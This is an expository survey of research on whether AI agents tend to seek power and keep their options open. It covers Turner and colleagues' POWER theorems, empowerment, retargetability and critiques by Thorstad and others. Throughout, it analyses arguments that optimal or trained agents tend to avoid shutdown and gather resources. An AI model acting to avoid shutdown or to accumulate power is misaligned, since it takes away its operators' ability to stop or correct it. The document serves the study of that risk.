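# Keeping options open as a sign of power-seeking in AI agents

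## Options and power: what is being defined

An agent keeps its options open when it avoids actions that would rule out things it could otherwise do later. AI safety researchers have taken an interest in this habit because it may be a sign of a more worrying tendency of capable AI agents to seek power. The basic link is that an agent can bring about many different futures if it continues to exist, has money and knows its surroundings well, but none once someone has switched it off.

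*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the worry its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself. Information improves its decisions, and almost any project can use matter and energy. But Bostrom noted that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, and that one without the technology to turn raw resources into something useful may not find them worth collecting.

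Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the thesis conflates two claims. The first is that certain things would help with many goals. The second is that many agents will pursue those things. This is harder to establish, because agents have several goals at once and do not sacrifice all the others to one. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank. The definitions in this section concern the first claim, since they measure how well placed an agent is, regardless of what it then does.

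### A world with eight states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines "option" and "power" precisely enough to prove theorems about them. Its running example is a small world with eight states, where a state is one complete situation the agent can be in. From the start state, the agent has three actions. One leads to a shutdown state, which it can never leave. The other two lead through an entrance into a room on the left or a room on the right, and the agent can't go back from either room. Beyond its entrance, each room has a lower and an upper state, and the agent can move between them. It can stay in either room's lower state for as long as it likes. It can also stay in the right room's upper state, but it must leave the left room's upper state after one step, which is the only difference between the rooms.

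A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. (In this example every probability is 0 or 1.) The agent's goal is specified separately by a reward function, which gives each state a number. A policy determines which action the agent takes in each state, and it is optimal for a given reward function if no other policy yields a higher total reward. In this total, a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 on every step from now on adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

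Formally, an option is a state visit distribution, which lists how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. With γ = 0.9, there is only one such list from shutdown, with ten discounted visits to shutdown. There are two from the lower left state. The agent can stay, which makes ten visits to that state, or go back and forth, which makes about 5.3 visits to the lower state and 4.7 to the upper. There are three from the lower right state, since the agent can stay, go back and forth, or move up once and remain there. A policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward, so the list contains everything about the policy that matters for reward.

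One of the three options on the right, going back and forth between the two states, is not the single best course under any reward function. If the upper state gives more reward, the agent does better to move up and stay. If the lower state gives more, it does better not to move, and if they give the same, going back and forth only ties with the other options. Turner and colleagues call such an option dominated and leave it out, because removing it doesn't change the best value the agent can attain under any goal. Counting dominated options would inflate the number of options an agent appears to have. On the left, going back and forth is not dominated, because an agent that gets the most reward in the upper left state cannot stay there and does best by returning every second step.

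The lower left and lower right states therefore have two undominated options each. A simple count would make them equally good, which seems wrong because the agent on the right can stay in either state permanently and the agent on the left cannot.

### From options to POWER

One way to rank states by power does not depend on the agent's goals. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, calls one state at least as powerful as another when every pattern of future visits available from the second is also available from the first. Equivalently, the first state's optimal value is at least as high under every possible reward function. This standard is so demanding that it leaves many pairs unranked. Shutdown and the lower right state are such a pair, because an agent whose only goal is to be in the shutdown state is better off in shutdown. Saying that the agent in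 the right room still has more power requires weighing goals against each other.

Turner and colleagues define power using one of several rival views from philosophy, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They start with a single goal, represented by a reward function R. The optimal value V∗(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward that any policy can earn from state s, so it measures how well the agent could do at that goal from there. Averaging this value over a probability distribution of reward functions gives a first measure of the ability to achieve a range of goals.

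That average has two defects. It includes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, over which the agent has no control. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, simply because a patient agent adds up more rewards. Subtracting the present reward R(s) cures the first defect, and a scaling factor cures the second:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V∗(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions. The subtraction leaves the weighted rewards from the next step onwards. Their weights sum to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front divides by this sum. For any one goal, the result is the best weighted average reward per step that the agent can get from the next step on. POWER is the average of these results over the goals the agent might have.

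Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The average draw is 1/2, and the average of the higher of two draws is 2/3. An agent in shutdown gets the same draw forever, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent in the lower right state can pick the better of two states and stay there, so its POWER is 2/3. An agent in the lower left state can also pick the better of two states for its next step, but if it moves to the upper one, it must come back down on the following step. It therefore gets the higher of two draws on every odd step, which averages 2/3, and the lower left state's draw on every even step, which averages 1/2. Weighting these averages by 1 and γ gives a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

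| State | Undominated options | Average optimal value at γ = 0.9 | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 5.00 | 0.500 |
| Lower left | 2 | 5.79 | 0.588 |
| Lower right | 2 | 6.50 | 0.667 |

So POWER distinguishes the two rooms, which a count of options could not do. The gap depends on how patient the agent is. As γ falls towards 0, the left-hand score rises to 2/3 and the gap disappears, because an agent that cares only about the next step loses nothing by having to leave afterwards.

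By the same reasoning, POWER grows with the number of options, but each new option adds less. If the agent can move in one step to any of n states and rest in the one it likes best, it gets the highest of n draws, which averages n/(n + 1). One resting state gives 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4, and ten give 10/11. The second option adds about 0.17 and the eleventh less than 0.01. These values are specific to the uniform distribution, but the gains also shrink for independent draws from any other common distribution. An agent with many options therefore gains little POWER from one more, and it gains none from a resting state whose reward always matches that of one it can already reach.

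No state can score higher than the average of the largest reward in the world, which is 8/9 for eight uniform draws. A state reaches this maximum if the agent can move from it to any state in one step with certainty and can stay there.

### Which actions seek power

POWER is a property of states, so Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing the states that actions lead to. One action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has, on average over the possible outcomes, at least as much POWER. In the example, each room's entrance has the same POWER as the lower state behind it. At γ = 0.9, going right therefore seeks more POWER than going left (0.667 against 0.588), and going left seeks more than shutting down (0.5). The definition sets no threshold above which an agent counts as a power-seeker, so whether going left counts as power-seeking depends on which action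 it is compared with.

The comparison also does not depend on the agent's motive. An agent whose only goal is to sit in the upper right state goes right to reach that state, and would do so even if every other state in the room disappeared. By the definition, its action still seeks more POWER than the alternatives. The definition also concerns only what the agent itself can reach. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand whether or when seeking POWER takes power away from other agents.

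If an agent can get from each of two states to the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. That is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99, so a move that a patient agent can undo at once makes almost no difference to its POWER. Large differences come from moves that are harder to undo, such as entering a room with no exit or being shut down.

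### The choice of goals

The scores so far all assume one distribution of goals, and a different distribution can reverse their order. If all the probability is on the reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, shutdown has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and the right room has 0. A less extreme distribution can also reverse the order. Suppose that with probability p the agent wants only shutdown, and that otherwise its rewards are the uniform draws used above. Shutdown then scores p + (1 − p)/2 and the lower right state scores (1 − p) · 2/3. These are equal at p = 1/7, and shutdown has more POWER when p is higher than that.

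This is awkward for a theory meant to explain what agents tend to do regardless of their goals. Turner and colleagues respond with theorems about most ways of reassigning rewards among states, which do not depend on picking one distribution. Oberman wants a measure that needs no distribution over reward functions, calling such a distribution the known weak point of power-seeking theorems. That seems right for his purpose, measuring what a particular person stands to lose by relying on an AI adviser, because the person has one set of values. For an agent whose goal nobody knows, some weighting is hard to avoid, and a uniform weighting assumes that every state is equally likely to be the one the agent wants.

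### Empowerment, a measure without goals

An older measure of open options does not refer to goals. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) observe that people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and explain this by a general preference for being prepared. An agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that its actions could transmit to its sensors a given number of steps later. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in that many steps. An agent that cannot influence anything it perceives has zero empowerment, which Salge and colleagues equate with death.

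The two measures agree on shutdown, where only one state is reachable and empowerment is therefore zero bits. They disagree on the two rooms. Empowerment is exactly one bit at both the lower left and lower right states, because from each the agent can be in either of two states after any given number of steps. Having to leave the upper left state does not lower empowerment, which depends on where the agent could be at one chosen moment, not on what it could have over time.

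Turner and colleagues raise two objections to empowerment. First, the number of steps over which it is measured is arbitrary, and in one of their examples empowerment alternates between values as that number goes from odd to even, so it never converges. Second, in another example, two states have the same empowerment at every horizon, even though the agent can choose an earlier and a later destination independently from only one of them. They grant that a version based on whole trajectories might handle such cases, and later work has taken that approach. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) defines empowerment over discounted state visits, much like those behind POWER, and so needs no fixed number of steps.

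A deeper difference is that empowerment is defined without reference to goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case where a robot controls what a person's actions can affect. The person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. Under one robot policy, the person can control seven switches but cannot achieve any of the goals. Under the other, the switches are frozen, but the person can achieve any of the goals with certainty. Even when computed over whole trajectories, the person's empowerment is 9 bits under the first policy and about 3.7 under the second, so a robot maximising it would choose the policy that leaves the person unable to achieve their goal.

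The example counts against empowerment, but POWER avoids the same problem only with a suitable distribution of goals. If every state received an independent uniform reward, each of the 128 switch settings would count as something the person might want, and a patient person would have more POWER at the useless switchboard too. Oberman notes that both measures reduce the futures open to an agent to a single number. They can rank two states in opposite orders only if neither state offers everything the other does. POWER at least makes the weighting of goals explicit, so people can debate it.

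### Agents that cannot find the best policy

POWER also assumes that the agent would find the best policy for any goal it might have. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lottery. Under some policy the reader picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the reader has the power to win. Empowerment has the same problem. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) observe that empowerment corresponds, in a sense, to a fully rational actor, while their own goal-based measure responds to the limits of the actor's rationality.

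Their remedy is to replace the optimal policy in the definition with the policy the agent would actually find for each goal. In a second small world that illustrates the change, the agent has 10 to the power of ten billion actions at every point. Half of them lead left at the first step and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one final state, another to a second, and all the rest to a third. With uniform rewards, the right side has a POWER of 3/4, for three final states, and the left side 2/3, for two. But an agent that learns by trial and error will in practice never find the two rare actions. For that agent, the right side offers only one outcome and is worth 1/2, less than the left side's 2/3.

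On the revised measure, the agent can gain power by learning, without moving. At the starting point, with γ at 1, it scores 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach the three easy final states, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five. The revision also changes what an observer can infer from a move. Someone who has only the map of this world would describe a step to the left as giving up POWER, but for an agent that doesn't know the two rare actions, that step keeps more options open.

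## When keeping options open is the best action

POWER measures how well placed an agent is, but whether moving to a state with more POWER is the agent's best action depends on its goal. An agent whose only goal is to be in the shutdown state does best to shut down at once. Any general result therefore has to be about a majority of goals, which requires a way of counting them.

An early version of the theory, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), assumed that every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues wrote that without this assumption they "could not prove much of interest", because a tailored distribution can make any part of the world attractive. In 2021 they replaced the assumption with a counting argument that can start from any reward function.

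### Counting goals by reassigning rewards

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions you can get by rearranging which state gets which number. In the eight-state world, a reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the rest has an orbit of eight, one for each state that could get the 1. A reward function that gives 1 to two states and 0 to the rest has an orbit of 28, because there are 28 ways to pick two states out of eight. The table sorts the reward functions in both orbits by which action is best from the start state at γ = 0.9.

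| Goal | Only left is best | Only right is best | Left and right tie for best | Only shutdown is best | All actions tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state worth 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two states worth 1 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote. Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the reward function R, such as the POWER of two states. Then f₁ ≥most f₂ means that in every orbit

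#{R : f₁(R) > f₂(R)} ≥ #{R : f₁(R) < f₂(R)},

where # is the number of orbit members that fit the description. The same definition works if R stands for a whole distribution over reward functions, since one can reassign the states in a distribution too.

This sense of "most" is weaker than the everyday one. A tie is enough to pass, as with the one-state goals, which split three to three between left and right. Goals that favour neither side are also left out of the count, so right passes on the two-state goals even though it is the single best action for only 10 of the 28.

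An example illustrates why going right is better for at least as many goals as going left. Suppose a goal gives 1 to the upper left state, 0.5 to the upper right state and 0 to everything else. At γ = 0.9, going left is worth 4.26, because the agent can collect 1 on every second step. Going right is worth slightly less, 4.05, because the agent can stay in the upper right state and collect 0.5 on every step. If the two rewards are swapped, going right is worth 8.10 and going left 2.13.

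This swap turns every goal that favours left into one that favours right. The agent can copy in the right room anything it could do in the left room, including going back and forth between the two states, so the swapped goal is worth at least as much on the right as the original was on the left. The swap never turns two different goals into the same one, so the goals that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

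The argument does not work in the other direction. If the upper right state gives 0.6 instead of 0.5, right is better both before the swap (4.86 against 4.26) and after it (8.10 against 2.56). Right is better for a majority of goals because of goals like this one.

### More options, more POWER

The general results replace the two rooms with any two sets of options. F(s) is the set of all options from state s, and F_nd(s) is the set of undominated ones. A swap φ is a relabelling that exchanges some states in pairs and leaves the others unchanged. One set of options contains a copy of another if φ turns every option in the second set into an option in the first.

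Proposition 6.6 concerns states. If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then at every discount rate

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ).

If s also has an undominated option that is not one of the copies, the reverse fails for γ strictly between 0 and 1, so s wins the vote outright in at least one orbit. The lower right state meets both conditions when compared with the lower left state. Both undominated options on the left, staying and going back and forth, have copies on the right. Going back and forth on the right is dominated, but it still counts as a copy because the agent only has to be able to do it. The extra option on the right is to move up and stay there.

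The proposition compares two states at a time. It implies that under most goals the lower left state has at least as much POWER as shutdown, and that under most goals the lower right state has at least as much as the lower left. But Turner and colleagues warn that this does not mean all three states fall in that order under most goals, because the two majorities may consist of different goals.

Proposition 6.9 moves from states to actions. Write F(s | a) for the options that begin with action a at state s, and suppose that F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′). Then there are two conclusions, each with a condition of its own:

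- If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then E[POWER after a] ≥most E[POWER after a′], where E averages over the states the action may lead to.
- If the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of these two actions (or an equivalent one) at s, then P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal).

Both hold at every discount rate, so they don't require the agent to care about the distant future. In the eight-state world, the agent can never return to the start after leaving it, and each room has only one way in. The conditions therefore hold at the start, so going right tends to seek POWER and to be optimal compared with going left.

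The requirement of an exact copy is demanding because options record when the agent visits each state as well as which states it visits, so the two sides have to match step by step. Suppose the right room had a one-step corridor in front of its entrance. No option on the right would then match the plan of reaching the lower left state on the second step and staying there, so the proposition would no longer apply, even though the right room is as good as before. Turner called the condition "pretty delicate" in an interview on the AXRP podcast. He suspects a tiny change in a world's transition probabilities would weaken the conclusion only slightly, but the 2021 paper leaves such near-matches to future work.

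### Where patient agents end up

A result for very patient agents avoids the problem of timing. In the long run, any policy settles into a pattern, such as staying in one state or going round a cycle. The share of time the agent then spends in each state is called a recurrent state distribution, or a lasting outcome below. From the start of the eight-state world, the agent can reach six lasting outcomes: staying in shutdown, in the lower left, in the lower right or in the upper right state, and going back and forth in either room. A policy is average-optimal if it leads to a lasting outcome with the highest average reward per step. Rewards on the way there don't affect this average, so a corridor makes no difference.

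Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of lasting outcomes, D and D′, that the agent can reach from the same state. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that the outcomes in these two sets share no states with any undominated outcome outside them. Then

P(an outcome in D is average-optimal) ≥most P(an outcome in D′ is average-optimal).

The reverse does not hold if D has an undominated outcome that is not one of the copies. In the example, D contains the three outcomes of the right room and D′ contains the two of the left room. Shutdown is the only other outcome, and it shares no state with D or D′, so ending up in the right room is better for most goals.

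Turner and colleagues expect this condition to hold often because many worlds have a regular structure. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its lasting outcomes divide into three matching sets. Randomness makes matches harder to find because the probabilities must then match exactly too.

Corollary 6.14 is the special case behind the claims about shutdown. Suppose the agent can make sure of settling permanently in a state x, and can also make sure of settling in at least one other state. Then

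P(an outcome other than staying in x is average-optimal) ≥most P(staying in x is average-optimal),

and the reverse fails if there is a third such state. This requires very little symmetry, because swapping x with the other state is enough.

Under the corollary, a robot that could idle forever in the middle of a room will tend not to stay there, but it may well pass through. Shutdown is different when the model represents it as a terminal state, because an agent that enters it can't leave and can end up elsewhere only by never entering. Average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown altogether if the agent can prevent it. Of the eight one-state goals in the example, one makes shutdown the best lasting outcome and four make some other outcome best. The other three reward the start state or one of the two entrances, which the agent can't revisit, so all lasting outcomes are equally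 good.

None of these theorems shows how far the majority exceeds half. The 2019 version could do so because it made a stronger assumption. In a small grid world from a standard AI textbook, with eleven places where the agent can remain, it found that 10/11 of reward functions lead a sufficiently patient agent to avoid one terminal state. If that state represents shutdown and the agent has to act to prevent it, the same share of goals favours doing so, however complicated the action is. This fraction comes entirely from treating the eleven places alike. In 2021, Turner and colleagues left open whether incentives are stronger in a world with a million suitable swaps than in a world with one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proved lower bounds that rise with the amount of power at stake.

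### Pac-Man without the score

In the video game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and dies if a ghost catches it. Turner and colleagues keep these rules but drop the score, so any reward function over the game's states is a possible goal. In their example, a ghost is about to catch the player. If the player moves left, it dies, and the game stays forever on a "game over" screen that shows the final position. Moving in another direction keeps thousands of lasting outcomes within reach, including the final screens of later levels.

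By the corollary, average-optimal policies tend not to go left. Turner explains on AXRP that if a goal rewards dying to this ghost, swapping the reward for that final screen with the reward for, say, dying on level 53 produces a goal that rewards staying alive for now. The tendency to survive therefore does not depend on the usual score, which most of these goals do not resemble.

Whether average-optimal agents tend to prefer survival depends on how the model describes death. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same screen. Dying now and dying on level 53 would then lead to the same lasting outcome, and Turner agreed that average-optimal agents would not necessarily prefer survival. Filan objected that one wouldn't expect a smart agent to behave this way, and Turner accepted that in this case one should look instead at agents that care a great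 deal about the future without being perfectly patient. Filan's objection seems right to me as a matter of modelling, because a result about survival should not depend on what a screen displays after the player dies.

The proof may also not apply when outcomes depend on chance. If the ghosts moved at random, the player might be unable to guarantee any particular final screen other than the one it gets by dying now. The corollary would then not apply, because it requires at least two outcomes that the agent can guarantee. Most people would still expect a player with almost any goal to avoid the ghost.

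Average reward is a limiting case, with γ equal to 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks more POWER at γ = 1 under some distribution of goals still does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding step for optimality to future work.

### More POWER can be a detour

At γ = 1, when two actions lead to separate sets of lasting outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other, the action that leaves more options also tends to give more POWER and to be optimal. Elsewhere, these properties need not occur together. In the example, the two lower states have the same number of undominated options but different POWER, and shutdown has more POWER than either if the distribution of goals favours it strongly enough.

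An optimal agent need not tend to seek POWER. Turner and colleagues show this with a small world in which the agent starts at s₁ and can go north to s₂ or north-east to s₃. From s₃ it can settle in either of two places. From s₂ it can settle in s₂ itself, or move on to s₃ and settle in either of those two places. At γ = 1 and with independent uniform rewards, s₂ has a POWER of 3/4 because the agent can settle in three places from there, and s₃ has a POWER of 2/3 because it can settle in two.

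Going north therefore seeks more POWER and keeps every outcome available, but it is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Each of the three places is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. If it likes s₂ best, it should go north. In the other two cases it can go to s₃ directly, and going through s₂ would only mean a step in a place it likes less.

This happens because POWER averages over goals, while whether an action tends to be optimal depends on how many goals favor it. Access to s₂ raises the average because some goals benefit from it a good deal, but more goals don't benefit. On AXRP, Turner compares this to someone who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. Spending a moment on an upgrade that adds the missing place would slightly increase the person's power, but most people would just go where they wanted. The counterexample also works with the orbit definition, since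 north *tends* to seek more POWER in the same world but does not tend to be optimal.

An optimal agent also has to give up some options to use others. At the start of the eight-state world, every lasting outcome is still within reach, and each of the three actions rules some of them out. A patient agent therefore loses POWER whichever action it takes, and going right counts as POWER-seeking only because going left or shutting down would lose more POWER.

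### Keeping a vase intact

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in it. It can break the vase now or later, but once it does, it can no longer bring about any future in which the vase is whole. Turner and colleagues take Proposition 6.9 to suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately. They don't work through a proof for this case, and even if they are right, the robot may still break the vase later.

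In the formal sense, the careful robot seeks more POWER than the clumsy one, but it gains no control over anyone, and the owner of the vase is better off. Turner uses the preservation of options as a safety measure in a method called attainable utility preservation, which rewards an agent for doing its task and penalises it for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. This gives the agent a reason to take a slightly longer path around a box instead of pushing it into a corner where it would be stuck. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring new options.

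Avoiding shutdown and sparing a vase both keep an agent's options open, but avoiding shutdown also takes away the operators' ability to stop or correct the agent. The theorems can't distinguish the two cases because a Markov decision process contains only one agent and treats other people as part of how the world responds to its actions.

### What the theorems leave out

All of these results assume an optimal policy and a finite world that the agent observes completely. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to generalise, but state that their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent agents will seek power.

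The vote also gives every reassignment of rewards equal weight. But AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so they are much more likely to end up with some members of an orbit than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, while adding that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that does not create bad incentives.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others when γ is close to 1. They describe this as an extrapolation from their theorems, which do not prove it.

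## Do the theorems predict what trained agents will do?

To get from the 2021 theorems to a forecast that trained agents will take power from people, one needs four claims:

1. Most possible goals favour keeping options open.
2. Trained agents pursue goals in roughly the way the model assumes.
3. The goals they end up with resemble a random draw from the possible ones.
4. For such agents, keeping options open means taking power from people.

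The theorems support only the first claim, and only in worlds with suitable symmetries. Critics dispute even that, because the number of goals on each side depends on how one divides the world into states.

### Dividing the world into states

Of the eight one-state goals in the eight-state world, one favours shutting down and six favour a room. If shutdown were instead ten slightly different states, such as ten resting positions for a robot's arm, and the agent could choose among them, there would be 17 one-state goals. Ten would favour shutting down and six would still favour a room, although nothing anyone cares about would have changed.

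In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes an objector who imagines a student writing about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog's content, every sequence of actions leads to a different state. Each state then has the same number of possible futures, and with independent uniform rewards, all states have the same POWER.

Turner replies that the modeller isn't free to choose the states. The rules of the game and the encoding of the agent's observations, such as Pac-Man's game screens, together determine them. So the claim that one game-over screen is actually 5 googolplex different states is a factual one about the encoding, and it is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

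This works for Pac-Man, because a reward function over screens cannot distinguish identical screens. It helps less with the blog, because an agent's observations could well include a record of its actions. Turner has conceded that in such a world most reward functions favour no particular kind of action, but adds that the goals people would want to give an agent are much more structured. That is probably true, but the argument then depends on a judgement about which goals are likely rather than a count of all goals.

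Thorstad makes a similar objection by changing the world, so that an appeal to encodings can't answer it. He replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can move around but never leave, and where it does nothing harmful. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so entering it is the better choice under most goals. A defender of the theorems can accept this, but then teaching agents about Dreamland would be an easy way to remove the danger. Alternatively, the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike Dreamland's states are and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but points out that it abandons the style of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

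The second answer seems right, and it still allows for some shutdown avoidance. An agent may value all sheep-counting equally but still prefer some outcomes outside Dreamland to others, and most goals of this kind would favour staying out. But whether agents have such goals depends on what they care about, and we can't learn that by counting states.

### Agents that are not optimal

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that agents find the best policy. They simplify Pac-Man to three endings: dying to a ghost, reaching a cherry and reaching an apple. An agent that values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0 will choose to die. The agent survives under four of the six ways to assign these three numbers to the endings.

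The same counting works for a decision rule that involves no reward. For example, suppose an agent has a dial that goes from 1 to 6, and it dies if the dial is at 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number turns the setting that leads to death into one that leads to survival, and the agent survives under five of the six settings.

Turner and Tadepalli call this property retargetability. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the agent ends up in a set of outcomes A when its setting is θ. The agent is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, then in every orbit

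#{θ : f(B | θ) > f(A | θ)} ≥ n · #{θ : f(B | θ) < f(A | θ)}.

For the dial, n is 5. An agent that dies under every setting is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it. An agent that picks one of the three endings at random trivially counts as retargetable, because it survives two times out of three under every setting. "Seeking power" in this sense therefore only means ending up in the larger set of outcomes, which an agent can do without aiming at anything.

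It also matters whether a change of setting redirects the agent between first moves or between final outcomes. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts on a platform with five possible first moves. Suppose climbing down the ladder is the only one that avoids death. An agent that picks whichever first move has the highest reward will tend to die, since the other four moves are fatal. An agent that chooses by final outcomes will tend to climb down, because it can reach far more outcomes alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of agent less worrying, but also less useful.

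For a training process, the setting is the reward function and the result is a trained agent. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no reward function can redirect it to the other rooms. Changing the rewards can redirect an algorithm that explores further. If its agent stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than a sword in another room, swapping the two rewards sends it to fetch the sword.

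Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable. They also speculate that advanced agents will have internal goals, that different rewards will produce different goals, and that training will therefore produce agents that seek power under most reward functions. A method useful for many tasks can plausibly redirect an agent among those tasks. But designers only need to redirect it among outcomes that somebody wants, which are a small and unusual part of all possible outcomes.

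### Reward and what an agent aims at

Turner is now among the critics of his own earlier framing. In reinforcement learning, reward is a number that the training process uses to adjust the agent's network. Turner and Tadepalli note that these adjustments shape how the network behaves in new situations but don't ensure that the agent will pursue reward there. Turner has since put the point more strongly, comparing reward to a setting for how much each training example changes the network. He thinks the 2021 paper badly confused reward with what an agent aims at. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and thinks the thousands of hours he spent proving power-seeking theorems were misdirected.

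He hasn't withdrawn the mathematics, though. After writing the 2022 paper, he defended its results as informative about agents that care about the consequences of their decisions, such as how many diamonds result. He also thought that retargetability, unlike the optimality results, might apply to realistic training.

If Turner is right about reward, we can't infer the share of trained agents that will avoid shutdown from the share of reward functions that make avoiding it optimal. We would need to know which goals training tends to produce.

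### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that a trained agent has a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, in the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both compatible goals. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

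Suppose the agent faces a new situation in which one action shuts it down and the others lead to different states, and neither shutdown nor those states occurred in training. If we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other states, every training reward stays the same, so the new goal fits the training just as well as the old one.

In this model, shutdown gives its reward only once, while the agent can return to some other states repeatedly. Suppose a goal gives 10 for shutdown and 1 for each visit to a recurring state, and the visits add up to 5 after discounting. Shutting down is then worth 10 and going to the recurring state 5. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth 1 and going to the recurring state 50. As long as rewards aren't negative and the discounted visits add up to more than 1, the swap turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that opposes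 it. With n such recurring states, at least n times as many goals in each orbit oppose shutdown as favour it, which gives a share of at least n/(n + 1), or 10/11 for ten states.

Krakovna and Kramar assume, as a simplification, that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly from the set of goals compatible with its training. CoinRun gives a reason to doubt this, because the agent there carried over a simple pattern from training rather than attaching arbitrary values to unfamiliar states. The theorem also requires that shutdown, and everything else the agent can reach from the new situation, lies outside the training data. If developers train an agent on shutdown, the swap used in the proof can change the training rewards, and the proof no longer works.

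Thorstad has a more general objection to counting reassigned goals. An agent in the eight-state world that values shutdown at 3, the two inner states of the left room at 2, those of the right room at 1 and everything else at 0 will shut itself down. Most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has, so the rearrangements matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them.

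Thorstad doubts that trained agents are likely to keep their options open just because most ways of assigning values to outcomes favour doing so. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. One of the two ways of assigning these values to the two acts favours robbery. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one.

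Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this, since they count only goals that fit the training. But they treat all of those goals as equally likely, whereas Thorstad expects an intelligent agent with an imperfect capacity for moral learning to end up with some goals far more often than others. His analogy with people depends on the assumption that AI agents learn values at least roughly as reliably as people do. Deciding between these views requires evidence about how training generalises, which neither counting goals nor comparing AI agents with people provides.

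### From options to power over people

Thorstad argues that even if trained agents do tend to keep their options open, defenders of the theorems replace the premise they need with a different one. They need to show that many agents will pursue goals to a degree that would disempower humanity, but the theorems bear most directly on whether an agent with such goals would resist shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop the agent, but not why it set out to disempower them. More POWER would also help an agent save the whales, if that were its goal.

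This seems right as an objection to the argument for catastrophe. But an agent with modest goals that avoids shutdown would still be a problem for its operators.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow addresses the question without Markov decision processes, imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia whose values for the possible outcomes are drawn randomly and independently. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. A bias towards keeping options open appears only when one choice leads to further choices.

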